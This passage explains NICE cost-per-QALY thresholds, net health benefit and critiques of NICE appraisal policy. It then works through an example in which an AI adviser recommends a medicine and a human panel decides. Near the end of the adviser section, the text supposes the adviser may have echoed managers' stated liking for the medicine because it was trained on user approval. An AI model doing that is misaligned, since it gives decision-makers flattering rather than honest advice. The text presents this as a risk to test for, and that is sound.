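If a treatment costs less than £25,000 per QALY, the committee normally approves it on the basis of that estimate. If it refuses, it has to say which inputs it finds implausible or how uncertain the estimate is. Above £25,000, the committee must also consider how certain the estimate is, what benefits the QALYs miss, and whether the treatment affects health inequalities. These considerations count for more towards the top of the £25,000 to £35,000 range, and beyond it the case for the treatment must get stronger as the cost rises. The committee would therefore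 have to weigh them before approving A, at £28,571, and could still approve a medicine with B's £37,500 if the case were strong enough. NICE explains that the new range applies only to medicines and other technologies that go through a technology appraisal, so a regional therapy service isn't automatically subject to it.

Committees also look at the health that a recommendation would cost other patients:

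net health benefit = QALYs gained − extra cost ÷ value of a QALY

NICE wants this at both ends of the range, with and without any extra weight for severity. The table assumes A's patients are ill enough to qualify for the 1.2 weight.

| Net health benefit of A | At £25,000 per QALY | At £35,000 per QALY |
|---|---|---|
| Without the severity weight | −30 | +39 |
| With the severity weight | +12 | +81 |

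The −30 means that, if the health service could gain a QALY elsewhere for £25,000, recommending A would leave patients as a whole 30 QALYs worse off. A committee must consider this loss first, but it may still recommend A because the manual accepts an ethical case for valuing gains to severely ill people more highly.

Committees want stronger evidence when a treatment would take up more of the budget, and can accept weaker evidence for rare diseases and for children, where good trials are hard to run. If a medicine looks promising but the evidence is uncertain, they can recommend it for up to five years while researchers collect more data. They publish their reasons and often consult on a draft, and the organisations that took part can appeal.

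In *An empirical ethics study of the coherence of NICE technology appraisal policy*, Charlton and DiStefano (2024) tested whether NICE's stated values fit together. They tried to arrange 7 values, 63 principles and 176 more specific standards from 20 policy documents into one consistent set. Most of the values fitted, including fairness, lawfulness and health. Four areas caused conflicts: how NICE defines cost-effectiveness, which groups it gives priority to, what it treats as reasonable when evidence is uncertain, and the separate importance it gives to innovation.

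NICE has long defended its decisions partly by pointing to its fair procedure. The procedure follows Norman Daniels and James Sabin's framework of "accountability for reasonableness", under which officials should give reasons that fair-minded people would see as relevant, and let others challenge them. Charlton and DiStefano accept that a fair procedure helps but deny that it is enough to make a decision just. They treat lasting inconsistency as a warning sign, though they admit that a perfectly consistent institution can still be wrong. Their study covers policy at the end of 2021, before the current manual, and doesn't examine what committees decided.

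In a separate paper, Charlton argues that NICE's published principles explain a lot about how it reaches decisions but little about the grounds for them. An authority could make the same mistake by recording who attended its meeting, which experts spoke and how members voted, but not how much weight the members gave to patients near death.

Manufacturers think the committees are too strict. ABPI's *Reviewing implementation in practice of the NICE Health Technology Evaluation Manual* (2025) found that 72% of the eligible appraisals in its database received no severity weight. ABPI also reports that in 56% of appraisals the committee settled on a threshold at or below the lower end of the old £20,000 to £30,000 range. ABPI's members would earn more if committees were more generous, and the figures don't show that the committees were wrong, since a low threshold is a sensible response to weak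 evidence. But they suggest that a company can't count on a threshold at the top of the range. The academic article *NICE's new methods* makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the special allowances NICE once made as exceptions have become the rule. Both complaints can be accurate, because NICE can have many allowances that its committees seldom apply.

### An adviser that recommends the medicine

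Suppose the authority asks an AI adviser, which recommends A. It says that the medicine costs £28,571 per QALY, is the only option that meets NICE's threshold, produces the most wellbeing, and helps the people with the least time left. The table covers each claim separately.

| Claim | What the scores checked | What they didn't check |
|---|---|---|
| A costs £28,571 per QALY | The arithmetic | Whether patients really live 1.5 years longer, at a weight of 0.7 |
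| Only A meets the threshold | True at £35,000 if B's gain is 0.04 | Whether B's gain is 0.043 or more, and whether the threshold applies to B |
| A produces the most wellbeing | True if the neutral point is below 0.67 | Where the neutral point is |
| A helps the people with the least time left | Nothing | Whether this is true, and how much priority it deserves |
| The authority should fund A | Nothing | Whether the authority shares the values behind the other claims |

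Checking the advice against the scores revealed no mistake in the adviser's sums, but it showed that the third claim depends on an unstated value judgment. A manager who only checked that 200 × 1.5 × 6 is 1,800 would have missed this.

The authority can test the recommendation by changing the numbers and asking again. If the adviser recommends A because of the WELLBYs, it should change its recommendation, or give another reason, when the managers set the neutral point at 2. If it recommends A with the same confidence at every neutral point, the WELLBYs did not affect its choice, and the managers should ask what did. They can also ask it to make the best case for B, and to say how many sets of assumptions it tried before choosing the ones it used.

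If the developer trained the adviser by rewarding answers that gained QALYs, we would expect it to agree with the QALY ranking, so its agreement is hardly evidence that A is the better choice. The managers would learn more from a score that played no part in the training. If the developer instead trained the adviser on users' approval, and the managers mentioned that they had already met the manufacturer and liked the medicine, the adviser may simply have agreed with them. They should ask again without mentioning the meeting or their opinion.

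### The decision and its record

Suppose a panel of nine, deciding on the authority's behalf, reads the adviser's answer, accepts its arithmetic and votes six to three for B. The panel's record might include these reasons.

The fund exists to improve residents' health and wellbeing, so the panel gave no separate credit for C's output. It set the neutral point at 2, close to the estimate from the largest survey. With that neutral point, A produces 1,200 WELLBYs and B produces 1,600.

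All nine members thought that patients near death should have some priority. A matches B if its WELLBYs are given a weight of 1.33. The majority chose a weight of 1.2, which raises A to 1,440 and leaves B ahead. The minority wanted 1.7, NICE's weight for the most severe conditions, which raises A to 2,040 and puts it ahead. Both sides understood the evidence, and further calculation would not have settled the vote.

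The panel also had to explain why it didn't follow the QALYs, which favour A with or without the extra weight. The majority thought the EQ-5D probably misses some of the harm of depression. The minority replied that life satisfaction might exaggerate the benefit of therapy, since therapists teach people to think about their lives more positively. The panel recorded both views, and asked for the number of doctor visits as its held-back measure partly because the minority could be right.

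Finally, the panel recorded what would change its mind. It funded B for one year. At a neutral point of 2 and a weight of 1.2, A would have ranked first if therapy raised satisfaction by less than 0.36 points. If the follow-up survey finds a smaller gain than that, or visits to the doctor don't fall, the panel will reconsider the decision. If it has to compare a hospice with a clinic for people with anxiety next year, it will use the same neutral point and weight or explain why it has changed them.
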